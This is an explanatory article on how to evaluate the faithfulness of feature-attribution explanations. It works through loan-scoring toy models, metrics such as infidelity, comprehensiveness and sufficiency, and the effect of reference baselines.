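# Choosing Faithfulness Metrics and Baselines for Evaluating Explanations of AI Models

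## What explanation methods produce and how benchmarks score them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why a trained model gave a particular output. Its main tools are explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and return an account of what produced that output. Different methods often return different accounts of the same output, so researchers build benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark runs several methods on the same models and scores the results. Researchers most want to score faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour.

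### One loan application, four sets of numbers

Suppose a lender's model adds up points towards refusing a loan. It uses four counts from the application: missed payments ($x_1$), credit cards at their limit ($x_2$), recent applications for other credit ($x_3$) and job changes in the past year ($x_4$). The formula is

$$s(x) = 6\min(x_1, x_2) + 4\min(x_3, 1) + x_4.$$

The model adds six points for each missed payment paired with a full card, four points if the applicant has recently applied elsewhere, however many times, and one point for each job change. An applicant with one missed payment, three full cards, two recent applications and one job change gets 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 points, and the lender refuses. An applicant with zero for all four inputs would get no points.

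*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines the model score $s$ as a real number derived from the model that rises with support for the output being explained. For a classifier, $s$ is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to that output. A rationale selects a set of important features without scoring them. The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the $k$ features with the highest values.

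Four well-known attribution methods, applied to the refused applicant, give these results:

| Feature (applicant's value) | Occlusion | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (1) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Cards at their limit (3) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications (2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Job changes (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

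Integrated Gradients ranks missed payments first, while Shapley values rank recent credit applications first. United States law requires creditors to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, so a lender who named only the top feature would give this applicant a different reason depending on the method.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by covering part of a photograph with a grey square. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with a ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". In the loan case, removing a feature means setting its count to zero. Zeroing either the missed payment or the cards removes the same six points, so those points are counted twice and the column adds up to more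 than the applicant's score.

The gradient method differentiates the score with respect to each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the size of this derivative. A derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes around the actual input. The applicant's second credit application did not change the score, so the function is flat there and the feature gets zero, even though having applied elsewhere added four points.

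Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this blind spot. The method accumulates gradients along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ (here, four zeros) to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The results always sum to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property called completeness. Along this line, the missed-payment count stays below the card count, so it alone determines the minimum and receives all six points.

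Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their widely used SHAP method on them. The procedure switches features from their reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, notes the change in score at each switch, and averages over every possible order. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values, this comes to

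$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The six points appear only once both missed payments and full cards have switched. Each switches second in half of the orders, so each gets three points.

The two methods give different answers because they take different routes from the reference input to the applicant, not because either is in error. Both columns sum to 11 and start from the same reference input, but Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, while Shapley values average over routes that change one feature at a time. The $\min$ term comes from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, who called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of the two answers. If a model only added up a separate contribution from each feature, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would agree exactly. Interactions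 between features make them differ, and capturing interactions is much of the reason for using a complex model. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace many of the disagreements to choices about the route, the reference point, what the absence of a feature means, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a method passes back through a network.

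Disagreements of this size also occur on real data. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named the phenomenon and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered it in their daily work.

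### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Asking an experienced loan officer which of the two explanations looks right would not break the tie, because it measures plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and a convincing explanation can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a deliberately extreme case, in which a system highlights words in a text to explain a model's decision. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations, so they follow the model when it is right, ignore it when it is wrong, and do better at their task. Yet every highlight is false, because the model never relied on the highlighted words or punctuation more than on the rest of the text.

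Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot check an explanation against the model's reasoning, since anyone who already understood that reasoning would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human-provided correct answers in the test, because wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. They warn that a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending alongside a persuasive explanation may mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

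Their argument about people holds for large networks, but less so for toy models. Anyone can read the loan formula and see exactly what it does. That still doesn't settle whether missed payments or credit applications "mattered most", so not knowing how the model works cannot be the whole difficulty.

Benchmarks instead test an attribution on the model. An experimenter can erase the features that the attribution ranks highest and check whether the model's score falls.

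### A benchmark run, step by step

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a large recent benchmark, shows that such a test requires someone to make a decision at every step. It compared 13 explanation methods on models that sort scanned pages by type, label the entries on receipts and forms, and answer questions about a page.

| Step | What somebody must decide | What Saifullah and colleagues decided |
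|---|---|---|
| Choose models and data | Which tasks, which trained models, how many inputs | Three tasks, eight datasets, four models; 50 to 1,000 documents per dataset |
| Generate explanations | Which score to explain, what counts as one feature, how to configure each method | Probability of the predicted label; whole words and square image patches; 200 samples or steps for methods that need them |
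| Alter inputs | What replaces a removed feature, how many go at once | For each type of input, the replacement that disturbed the model least; 1% of features at a time where the metric allowed it |
| Compute metrics | Which formulas, how to average over inputs | 17 metrics covering faithfulness, complexity, robustness and formal axioms; the mean per dataset |
| Rank methods | How to combine results, what difference is large enough to count | Average rank over all datasets and models; significance tests at the 5% level |

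Some of these decisions seem minor but affect the result. For example, language models split long words into several pieces, and each piece gets its own attribution. Saifullah and colleagues add up the attributions for each word and divide by the number of pieces, so that long words don't score higher just because of their length. Their label-the-entries task requires a separate explanation for every word on the page, because each word has its own predicted label.

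The third and fourth steps are the core of the run. A faithfulness metric is a formula that turns an explanation and the model's responses into a score. To compute a typical one, the software sorts the features by attribution, replaces the top 1%, runs the model again, then does the same with the next 1%, and so on, recording how fast the model's output falls. In a small version using the loan application, zeroing the top feature from Integrated Gradients lowers the output by 6 points and zeroing the top Shapley feature lowers it by 4, so Integrated Gradients ranks higher. A metric that kept the top feature and zeroed the other three would reverse the order.

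Occlusion performed best on faithfulness in *DocXEval*, as was partly to be expected. It measures how the model's score changes when features are removed, and many of the faithfulness metrics measure nearly the same thing. The metrics also used the same feature groupings and replacement values as the explanation methods. The result is good evidence that occlusion predicts the effect of that kind of removal, but weaker evidence that it would perform best under another kind.

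In the final step, the benchmark converts metric values to ranks before averaging them, because the metrics use different scales. This discards the size of the gaps between methods. Significance tests showed that many of these gaps were not meaningful. On two of the 17 metrics, all or nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable. One of the two gives only 0 or 1, and a single small rise in an otherwise steady decline is enough for a 0, so nearly everything scored 0. After seeing the results, Saifullah and colleagues made one more decision, judging both metrics unsuitable for this setting.

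Their overall verdict is also based on inspecting sample explanations. Integrated Gradients was among the three most consistent methods, but it scattered importance across whole documents, and they preferred occlusion's compact maps. Readers may reasonably prefer compact maps, but compactness is little evidence of faithfulness, since a faithful map would be scattered if the model really did use the whole document.

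### Two things called a baseline

Papers in this field use "baseline" in two unrelated senses. A reference baseline is the value or procedure that replaces a removed feature, such as zero in the loan case or the grey square on the photographs. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and most faithfulness metrics use a reference baseline, and changing it can change the top feature. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), use of revolving credit became the leading reason for an applicant's poor score when the applicant was compared with approved applicants who had similar payment histories, even though the applicant's record and the model stayed the same.

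A random control is a randomly generated explanation that a real one should beat. *DocXEval* includes one in the area over the perturbation curve, a metric that tracks how much the model's score falls as features are removed. To rank methods, the benchmark scores the removal of features in the order an explanation gives, then subtracts the score for removing them in random order. Without the subtraction, every method would look good on a model whose score drops sharply whenever any feature is missing.

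The loan case shows that a respectable method can score below a random control. Zeroing one feature picked at random lowers the score by (6 + 6 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 4.25 points on average. Zeroing the top feature from Integrated Gradients lowers it by 6, but zeroing the top Shapley feature lowers it by only 4. This doesn't prove that the Shapley explanation is worthless, because Shapley values divide the score among the features, and the largest share need not go to the feature whose removal lowers the score most. Replacing the zeros with another reference baseline could change all of these numbers, while a new random control would change only the average that the explanations are compared with.

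Authors also call rival methods or simpler models "baselines". Saifullah and colleagues use the word both for replacement values and for two text-only models in their comparison.

### Three levels of evaluation

Formulas are only one way to evaluate an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

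Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. It is expensive, but it directly tests what the system is for. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or name a change to the input that would alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formula as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best when human experiments have already validated the kind of model under study, when a method is still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical.

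Faithfulness metrics belong to the functionally-grounded level, and so does the whole *DocXEval* ranking. For usefulness, formulas are roughly a substitute for the true test, which is the real task. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, call computable qualities such as faithfulness "properties" rather than "evaluation metrics", because in their view the final measure is how well an explanation helps a user do a task. But success on the real task does not show that an explanation is faithful. The system with the random highlights would pass an application-grounded test because its users do perform better, yet it would misdescribe the model every time.

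Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite evidence in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that success at a simplified task, predicting a model's output, is a weak indicator of success in real tasks, because the exercise does not capture what users need an explanation for. Doshi-Velez and Kim had listed which proxies suit which applications as an open problem, and Liao and colleagues still described it as one five years later.

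## Faithfulness metrics and the claims they test

An attribution is a list of numbers that can be read as different claims. In the loan case, Integrated Gradients gave missed payments a 6. This could mean that zeroing the missed payments would lower the score by six points, which is true. It could also be read as saying that missed payments are enough to explain most of the refusal, which is false because an application with one missed payment and nothing else would score zero. Researchers have built different metrics to test these claims, and Shanklin and colleagues sort eight of the metrics into three families according to the claims they test.

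For a rationale $R$, let $x^{\setminus R}$ be the input without the features in $R$, and let $x^{R}$ be the input with only those features. In the worked examples below, removing a feature means setting it to zero.

### Attributions that predict score changes

The most literal claim is that the attributions predict how the score will respond when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured the error of those predictions and called it infidelity:

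$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

To compute infidelity, the software draws a change $I$ from a distribution $\mu$ the experimenter chooses, subtracts it from the input and runs the model again. The predicted fall in the score is $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted fall and the actual one, so lower is better.

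The multiplication assumes that an attribution is a rate per unit of the feature, as a gradient is. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values already give whole contributions, so their predicted fall is just the sum of the attributions of the removed features. Yeh and colleagues say that the two kinds should not compete directly. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's values turns it into a contribution too, and all four methods from the loan case then get these infidelities:

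| Altered inputs | Occlusion | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature zeroed at a time | 0 | 13 | 9 | 4.5 |
| All four features zeroed at once | 36 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion ranks best in the first row and worst in the second, although the model and the attributions are the same in both. Occlusion computes each attribution by zeroing one feature at a time, so it always correctly predicts the effect of zeroing a single feature. When all four features are zeroed together, it predicts that the score of 11 will fall by 17 points, because it counts the six shared points twice.

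Yeh and colleagues proved general results of this kind. If the experimenter removes features one at a time, occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity. If the changes are tiny nudges to single features, the gradient does. A single jump from the input to the reference baseline gives zero infidelity to any method with the completeness property, such as Integrated Gradients. Shapley values come out best when the experimenter removes random groups of features and gives extra weight to very small and very large groups. For a general distribution, the best attribution is the ordinary least-squares fit of a linear model to the score changes, provided that the matrix below has an inverse:

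$$\phi^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr].$$

A report that a method has low infidelity means little unless the reader knows which changes the experimenter made to the input. Experimenters can have good reasons for preferring some changes to others. For instance, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches of an image instead of scattered pixels. They argue that blanking out scattered pixels tests little, because the neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information.

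Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, test a weaker claim, that the attributions rise and fall in step with the score changes. Their metric, now usually called faithfulness correlation, is

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

The experimenter fixes a group size $n$, replaces each group of $n$ features with reference values, and correlates the fall in the model's score with the sum of the group's attributions. With 100 features there are more than $10^{20}$ groups of 20, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample of groups and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the correlation unchanged but make the explanation's infidelity much worse.

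Group size matters as much here as the distribution of changes does for infidelity. In the loan case, zeroing one feature at a time gives a correlation of 1.00 for occlusion and 0.70 for Shapley values. Zeroing pairs lowers occlusion to 0.47, below the 0.66 for Shapley values, because occlusion predicts a combined effect of twelve points for missed payments and full cards when the actual effect is six.

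### Features whose removal lowers the score

Many people who use an attribution look only at the top of the list and take it that the output depends on those features. The obvious test is to remove them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, call the resulting fall comprehensiveness:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

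Here $s$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and higher values of the metric are better. A negative value means that removing the words that supposedly explain the prediction raised this probability.

Comprehensiveness needs a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues keep the $k$ words with the highest attribution scores, where $k$ is the average length of the human-marked passages in the dataset. The human annotations therefore determine the rationale's length but not which words it contains. To depend less on one value of $k$, DeYoung and colleagues also average the fall in predicted probability from removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

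They took the idea of averaging from image research. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) introduced the area over the perturbation curve, which sums up a whole sequence of removals:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the $k$ highest-ranked regions have gone. The reported figure is the average of this quantity over all test images. In the original experiments, each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and the software overwrote it with random values. It did this for the top 100 regions, which covered 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. Stopping there was deliberate, because the order of the unimportant regions was of no interest. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer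 at a time, did better than the gradient on all three image collections.

Deletion is nearly the same metric as the area over the perturbation curve. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) remove pixels in order of importance, plot the class probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve. A steep early drop leaves a small area, so lower is better. With the same replacement values, steps and weighting, subtracting this area from the original score would give the area over the perturbation curve.

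All these values need to be compared with those from a random order. On film reviews, removing words in LIME's order lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for a random order. On commonsense questions, the order came from attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word when combining them. Removing words in that order lowered the probability by 0.080, against 0.072 for a random order, which gives almost no reason to trust the attention weights as a ranking.

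Metrics also differ in whether they keep the sign of the change in output. The OpenXAI benchmark's prediction gap on important features adds noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in the output. If disturbing a feature raises the probability, that counts in the explanation's favour under this metric but against it under comprehensiveness. In their survey, Subhash and colleagues write comprehensiveness itself with an absolute value, though the original formula has none. Two benchmarks could therefore both report "comprehensiveness" but score an explanation differently when it highlights a word that lowered the predicted probability.

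### Features that are enough on their own

An output can depend on a feature that could not produce it alone, as the refusal depends on missed payments. DeYoung and colleagues therefore pair comprehensiveness with sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the features named in the rationale $R$ remain, so lower is better. Keeping only $R$ is the same as removing everything else, so the sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of the features it leaves out. A rationale does well on both metrics if removing it lowers the score a lot and removing the other features lowers it only a little.

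A rationale that scores well on comprehensiveness may not score well on sufficiency. On five of the seven *ERASER* datasets, rationales from the gradient scored better than those from attention weights on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, although some of the gaps were small. Sufficiency can also be negative. It averaged −0.079 for LIME on questions about short passages, so the model was on average more confident with only LIME's top words than with the full text.

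For the insertion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore pixels in order of importance, and measure the area under the probability curve, where a larger area is better. They start from a blurred image because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can add evidence that wasn't in the photograph. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

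The paper that introduced the two metrics also introduced RISE, the explanation method they were first used to promote. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it was visible. This is close to what insertion measures, so RISE had an advantage on that metric, as occlusion did on the removal metrics in *DocXEval*. However, both metrics avoid relying on human judgement, as Jacovi and Goldberg advise. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that comparing maps with a human-drawn outline of a car would penalise a faithful map for highlighting the road.

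The prediction gap on unimportant features, also from OpenXAI, tests the stricter claim that the remaining features do not matter. It adds noise to every feature outside the top $k$ and averages the absolute change in the model's output, so lower is better. If disturbing those features raises the output, sufficiency improves but the prediction gap gets worse. An explanation that includes the evidence for a diagnosis but omits the evidence against it could therefore score very well on sufficiency, but the omission would worsen its prediction gap.

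### A common form for the metrics

Shanklin and colleagues show that all eight metrics they examine fit one template with three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the experimenter sets against the original. The assessment turns the model's scores on the original and on one altered input into a value, with higher values counting in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines those values into one number. For an explanation $e$,

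$$\mathrm{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr],$$

where $\omega$ is a comparison drawn from the distribution $\nu$, $\ell$ is the assessment, $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation, and $\Sigma$, the specification, stands for all three choices together. Here is one metric from each family in this form:

| Metric | Comparisons: the altered input $x'$ | Assessment | Aggregation |
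|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | $x - I$, with $I$ drawn from $\mu$ | $-\bigl(s(x) - s(x') - \phi^\top(x - x')\bigr)^2$ | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | $x^{\setminus R}$ | $s(x) - s(x')$ | Mean (of one value) |
| Sufficiency | $x^{R}$ | $s(x') - s(x)$ | Mean (of one value) |

Infidelity has a minus sign and sufficiency has a reversed subtraction so that higher values are better in every row. The other metrics need small changes. Faithfulness correlation uses a pair of numbers as its assessment, the fall in the score and the sum of the attributions, and aggregates the pairs with a correlation instead of a mean. The area over the perturbation curve differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons, which cover many set sizes instead of one.

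Shanklin and colleagues impose conditions to keep the three parts separate. The experimenter may not use further model outputs to pick the comparisons. The assessment may use the model only through $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. When each assessment is a single number, raising one must never lower the total. The explanation must affect the comparisons, the assessment or both. A metric rewritten in three parts must rank every pair of explanations as the original does. Some metrics can be split in more than one way, because a calculation can belong to either the assessment or the aggregation.

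The table also shows that the metrics differ in how they choose altered inputs. Infidelity tests every explanation on the same altered inputs, so only the explanations' predictions differ. Under comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each explanation determines its own altered input. One explanation's input may resemble the training data while another's does not, and part of the gap between their scores may come from that difference.

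Remove and Retrain (ROAR) falls outside the template, which covers only tests that hold one model fixed and vary its input. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019. It removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and checks how far accuracy falls. This means $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ no longer come from the same function. Because the new model is trained on inputs with missing parts, a fall in accuracy is less likely to be caused by the inputs being unfamiliar.

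Because ROAR trains a new model, it can miss features that the original model relied on. Suppose a lender's data lists each applicant's income both per month and per year, and the model uses only the yearly figure. ROAR removes the yearly figure from every application and trains a new model, which learns to use the monthly figure instead, so accuracy stays the same. ROAR's result would suggest that yearly income was unimportant, even though the original model relied on it completely. ROAR measures how much information about the right answer the data loses, which is useful to know but is different from what the original model used. Practical guidance does not always separate the two. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that analyse images of tissue, recommends checking the faithfulness of RISE maps with either insertion and deletion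 or ROAR, as if they were interchangeable.

### Four features and three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that metrics from the three families can disagree completely, even about a tiny model. Their model has four yes/no features and scores 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The example compares three explanations, and the rationale metrics use the two highest-ranked features of each.

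| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best in exactly one column. The infidelity column is based on removing one feature at a time, and (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts every resulting change exactly. For (2, 4, 3, 1), the errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares average 102 / 4 = 25.5. For (2, 1, 4, 3), the errors are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and their squares average 112 / 4 = 28. In both cases, nearly all of the infidelity comes from giving feature 1 a score of 2 instead of 12.

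The other two columns depend on what happens when features go in pairs:

| Pair removed | Sum of the two single costs | Actual cost | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 19 | 1 |

Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone loses almost nothing, but removing both loses 19 of the 20 points, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. The explanation that names them therefore scores best on comprehensiveness. The same interaction gives (12, 3, 2, 1) poor sufficiency, because keeping only features 1 and 2 means removing 3 and 4, which leaves one point. The explanation (2, 4, 3, 1) scores best on sufficiency because it leaves out features 1 and 4, and removing them loses the fewest points of any of these pairs.

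If the model had added up a separate contribution from each feature, removing a pair would always change the output by the sum of the changes from removing each feature alone. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) would then have scored best in all three columns. Interactions between features produce the three different winners here. But rankings can also reverse in an additive model, because an attribution with the right order and badly wrong sizes can beat another on comprehensiveness and lose to it on infidelity.

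The score in this example behaves normally. It never rises when a feature is removed, and dividing everything by 20 turns it into a probability without changing any ranking. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) accounts perfectly for single removals, so this is not a case of infidelity failing to detect a bad explanation. The top-two rule turns the explanation into a claim about a pair of features, and that claim scores poorly.

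### Two features that do the same job

Features 3 and 4 partly cover for each other. The case is harder when two features are full substitutes. Suppose another lender's model adds ten points if either of two credit bureaus, A and B, reports a bankruptcy, and two points for a recent change of address:

$$s(x) = 10\max(a, b) + 2c.$$

An applicant with all three marks scores 12. Bankruptcy accounts for most of the score, but how an explanation should show this depends on the metric.

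| Features named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau A's report | 0 | 2 |
| Change of address | 2 | 10 |
| Both bureau reports | 10 | 2 |
| Bureau A's report and change of address | 2 | 0 |

If the explanation may name only one feature, comprehensiveness ranks the change of address above a bankruptcy report worth five times as much, because removing bureau A's report changes nothing while bureau B's is still there. Sufficiency ranks the two features correctly. If the explanation may name two features, comprehensiveness ranks the pair of bureau reports first. Sufficiency ranks one report plus the change of address first, since a second report adds nothing to the first. An applicant who received the explanation selected by sufficiency and got bureau A to correct its record would still have the same score.

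Metrics that test predictions do no better, because no three numbers can predict the effect of every removal in this model. Removing either report alone leaves the output unchanged, so each would need an attribution of zero, but removing both lowers the output by ten. Subhash and colleagues point out that all attributions have this limit because they give each feature its own number even when a group of features acts together. Occlusion gives the attributions (0, 0, 2), and Shapley values give (5, 5, 2). When one feature is removed at a time, the faithfulness correlation is +1 for occlusion and −1 for Shapley values, and these results reverse when two are removed at a time. Changing the number of features removed at a time can therefore move a metric from its best possible value to its worst.

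Occlusion double-counted the shared points in the first loan model, but here it does not count them at all. Shanklin and colleagues raise the same problem for credit decisions. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, testing them one at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

Curve metrics do somewhat better, because they keep removing features after the first removal has had no effect. Averaged over the four stages of removal, from no features to all three, the score falls by 5.5 points when the two reports are removed first, 4 when the change of address is removed first, and 3.5 when it is removed between the reports. The area over the perturbation curve is therefore largest for the order that ranks bankruptcy highest. With insertion, the order with the change of address in the middle does best, averaging 8.5 against 8 for the two reports first, because B's report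 adds nothing once A's has been inserted.

Substitutes also make a low comprehensiveness score ambiguous. Subhash and colleagues treat comprehensiveness as a test for false positives, meaning features that the explanation names although they don't matter. DeYoung and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, so a low score could point to a missing feature. The comprehensiveness score for A's report alone is zero, which could mean that A's report is irrelevant, as on the first reading, or that the explanation should have named B's report too, as on the second. Removing both reports would settle it, since the model's score would drop from 12 to 2, but a test that removes only the features an explanation names doesn't include that comparison.

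## What it means to remove a feature: the reference baseline

So far, removing a feature has meant setting it to zero, simply for convenience. The first lender's formula contains the term $6\min(x_1, x_2)$, which can't be computed without a value for $x_1$. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models likewise need a complete input, so an experimenter can only simulate a feature's absence. In practice, removing a feature means replacing it with something else, called the reference baseline.

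One way to avoid replacing removed features is to train a separate model for every subset of features, but this takes 16 models for four features and more than a million for twenty. Another problem, which ROAR shares, is that the results would describe those models instead of the original.

Another way is to use a model that accepts missing inputs. A vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, can run on only some of the patches. XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees, sends a missing value down a default branch, though this is itself a kind of replacement. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested XGBoost on three medical datasets. On two of them, its own handling of missing values skewed its predictions towards some classes more than filling in average values did.

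### A linear model with two answers

The choice of replacement matters even for a linear model such as $s(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, which gives the input $(6, 1)$ a score of 9. Replacing feature $i$'s value with $b_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight.

| Reference baseline | Fall from replacing feature 1 | Fall from replacing feature 2 | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
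| (0, 0) | 6 | 3 | Feature 1 |
| (5, −1) | 1 | 6 | Feature 2 |

The order flips even though the model and the input stay the same. Interactions cannot be the cause, because the model has none. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would all give 6 and 3 with the upper baseline, and 1 and 6 with the lower one.

Both rows are correct. A value of 6 is far from 0 but close to 5, so feature 1 explains much of the difference from the input $(0, 0)$ and little of the difference from $(5, -1)$. In general, feature 1 contributes more than feature 2 whenever $b_1 - 3b_2 < 3$, and the two contribute equally with the baseline $(3, 0)$. Two people who disagree about which feature matters more may therefore agree completely about the model and disagree only about which baseline to use.

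Faithfulness metrics have the same problem. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, an explanation that names feature 1 gets a comprehensiveness of 6, and one that names feature 2 gets 3. With $(5, -1)$, the scores are 1 and 6. A benchmark that uses $(5, -1)$ would therefore give a low score to an attribution computed from $(0, 0)$, even though neither calculation contains a mistake.

### What each replacement compares

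Covert and colleagues found fourteen ways of removing features among 26 explanation methods. The main ones used for replacement express different contrasts:

| Replacement | What the change in the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | The effect of the actual value compared with zero | Zero may be a meaningful value |
| Mean | The effect compared with an average value | The average may match no real case |
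| Blur | The effect of fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Random noise | The effect compared with arbitrary values | The result may look like nothing in the training data |
| Draws from the data, independent of the other features | The effect compared with other values that occur, with the remaining features fixed | Impossible combinations |
| Draws from the data, conditional on the other features | What the feature adds to the information in the others | Hard to estimate; can credit features the model does not use |
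| Generated infill | Roughly the same as conditional draws, usually for images | Depends on what the generator has learned |
| A chosen reference case | The difference between this input and a named alternative | Somebody must justify the alternative |

Zero works as a baseline for a count of missed payments, where it means "none", but not for features whose numbers are only labels. If a lender codes the purpose of a loan as 0 for a car, 1 for a house, 2 for a business and 3 for study, setting the purpose to zero turns every applicant into a car buyer. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) warn that zero makes attributions meaningless for such features. A black baseline causes a related problem in images. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even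 if the model recognises a crow by its black feathers.

A mean can be taken over a whole dataset or over a small region. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over parts of an image and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information than using one colour for all segments. The gap grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is often nearly uniform, so filling it with its average colour changes little.

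Blurring assumes that features have neighbours, as pixels do. The columns of a table usually come in an arbitrary order, so Haug and colleagues shuffled them 1,000 times and averaged the results. Blurring then performed almost identically to a constant value.

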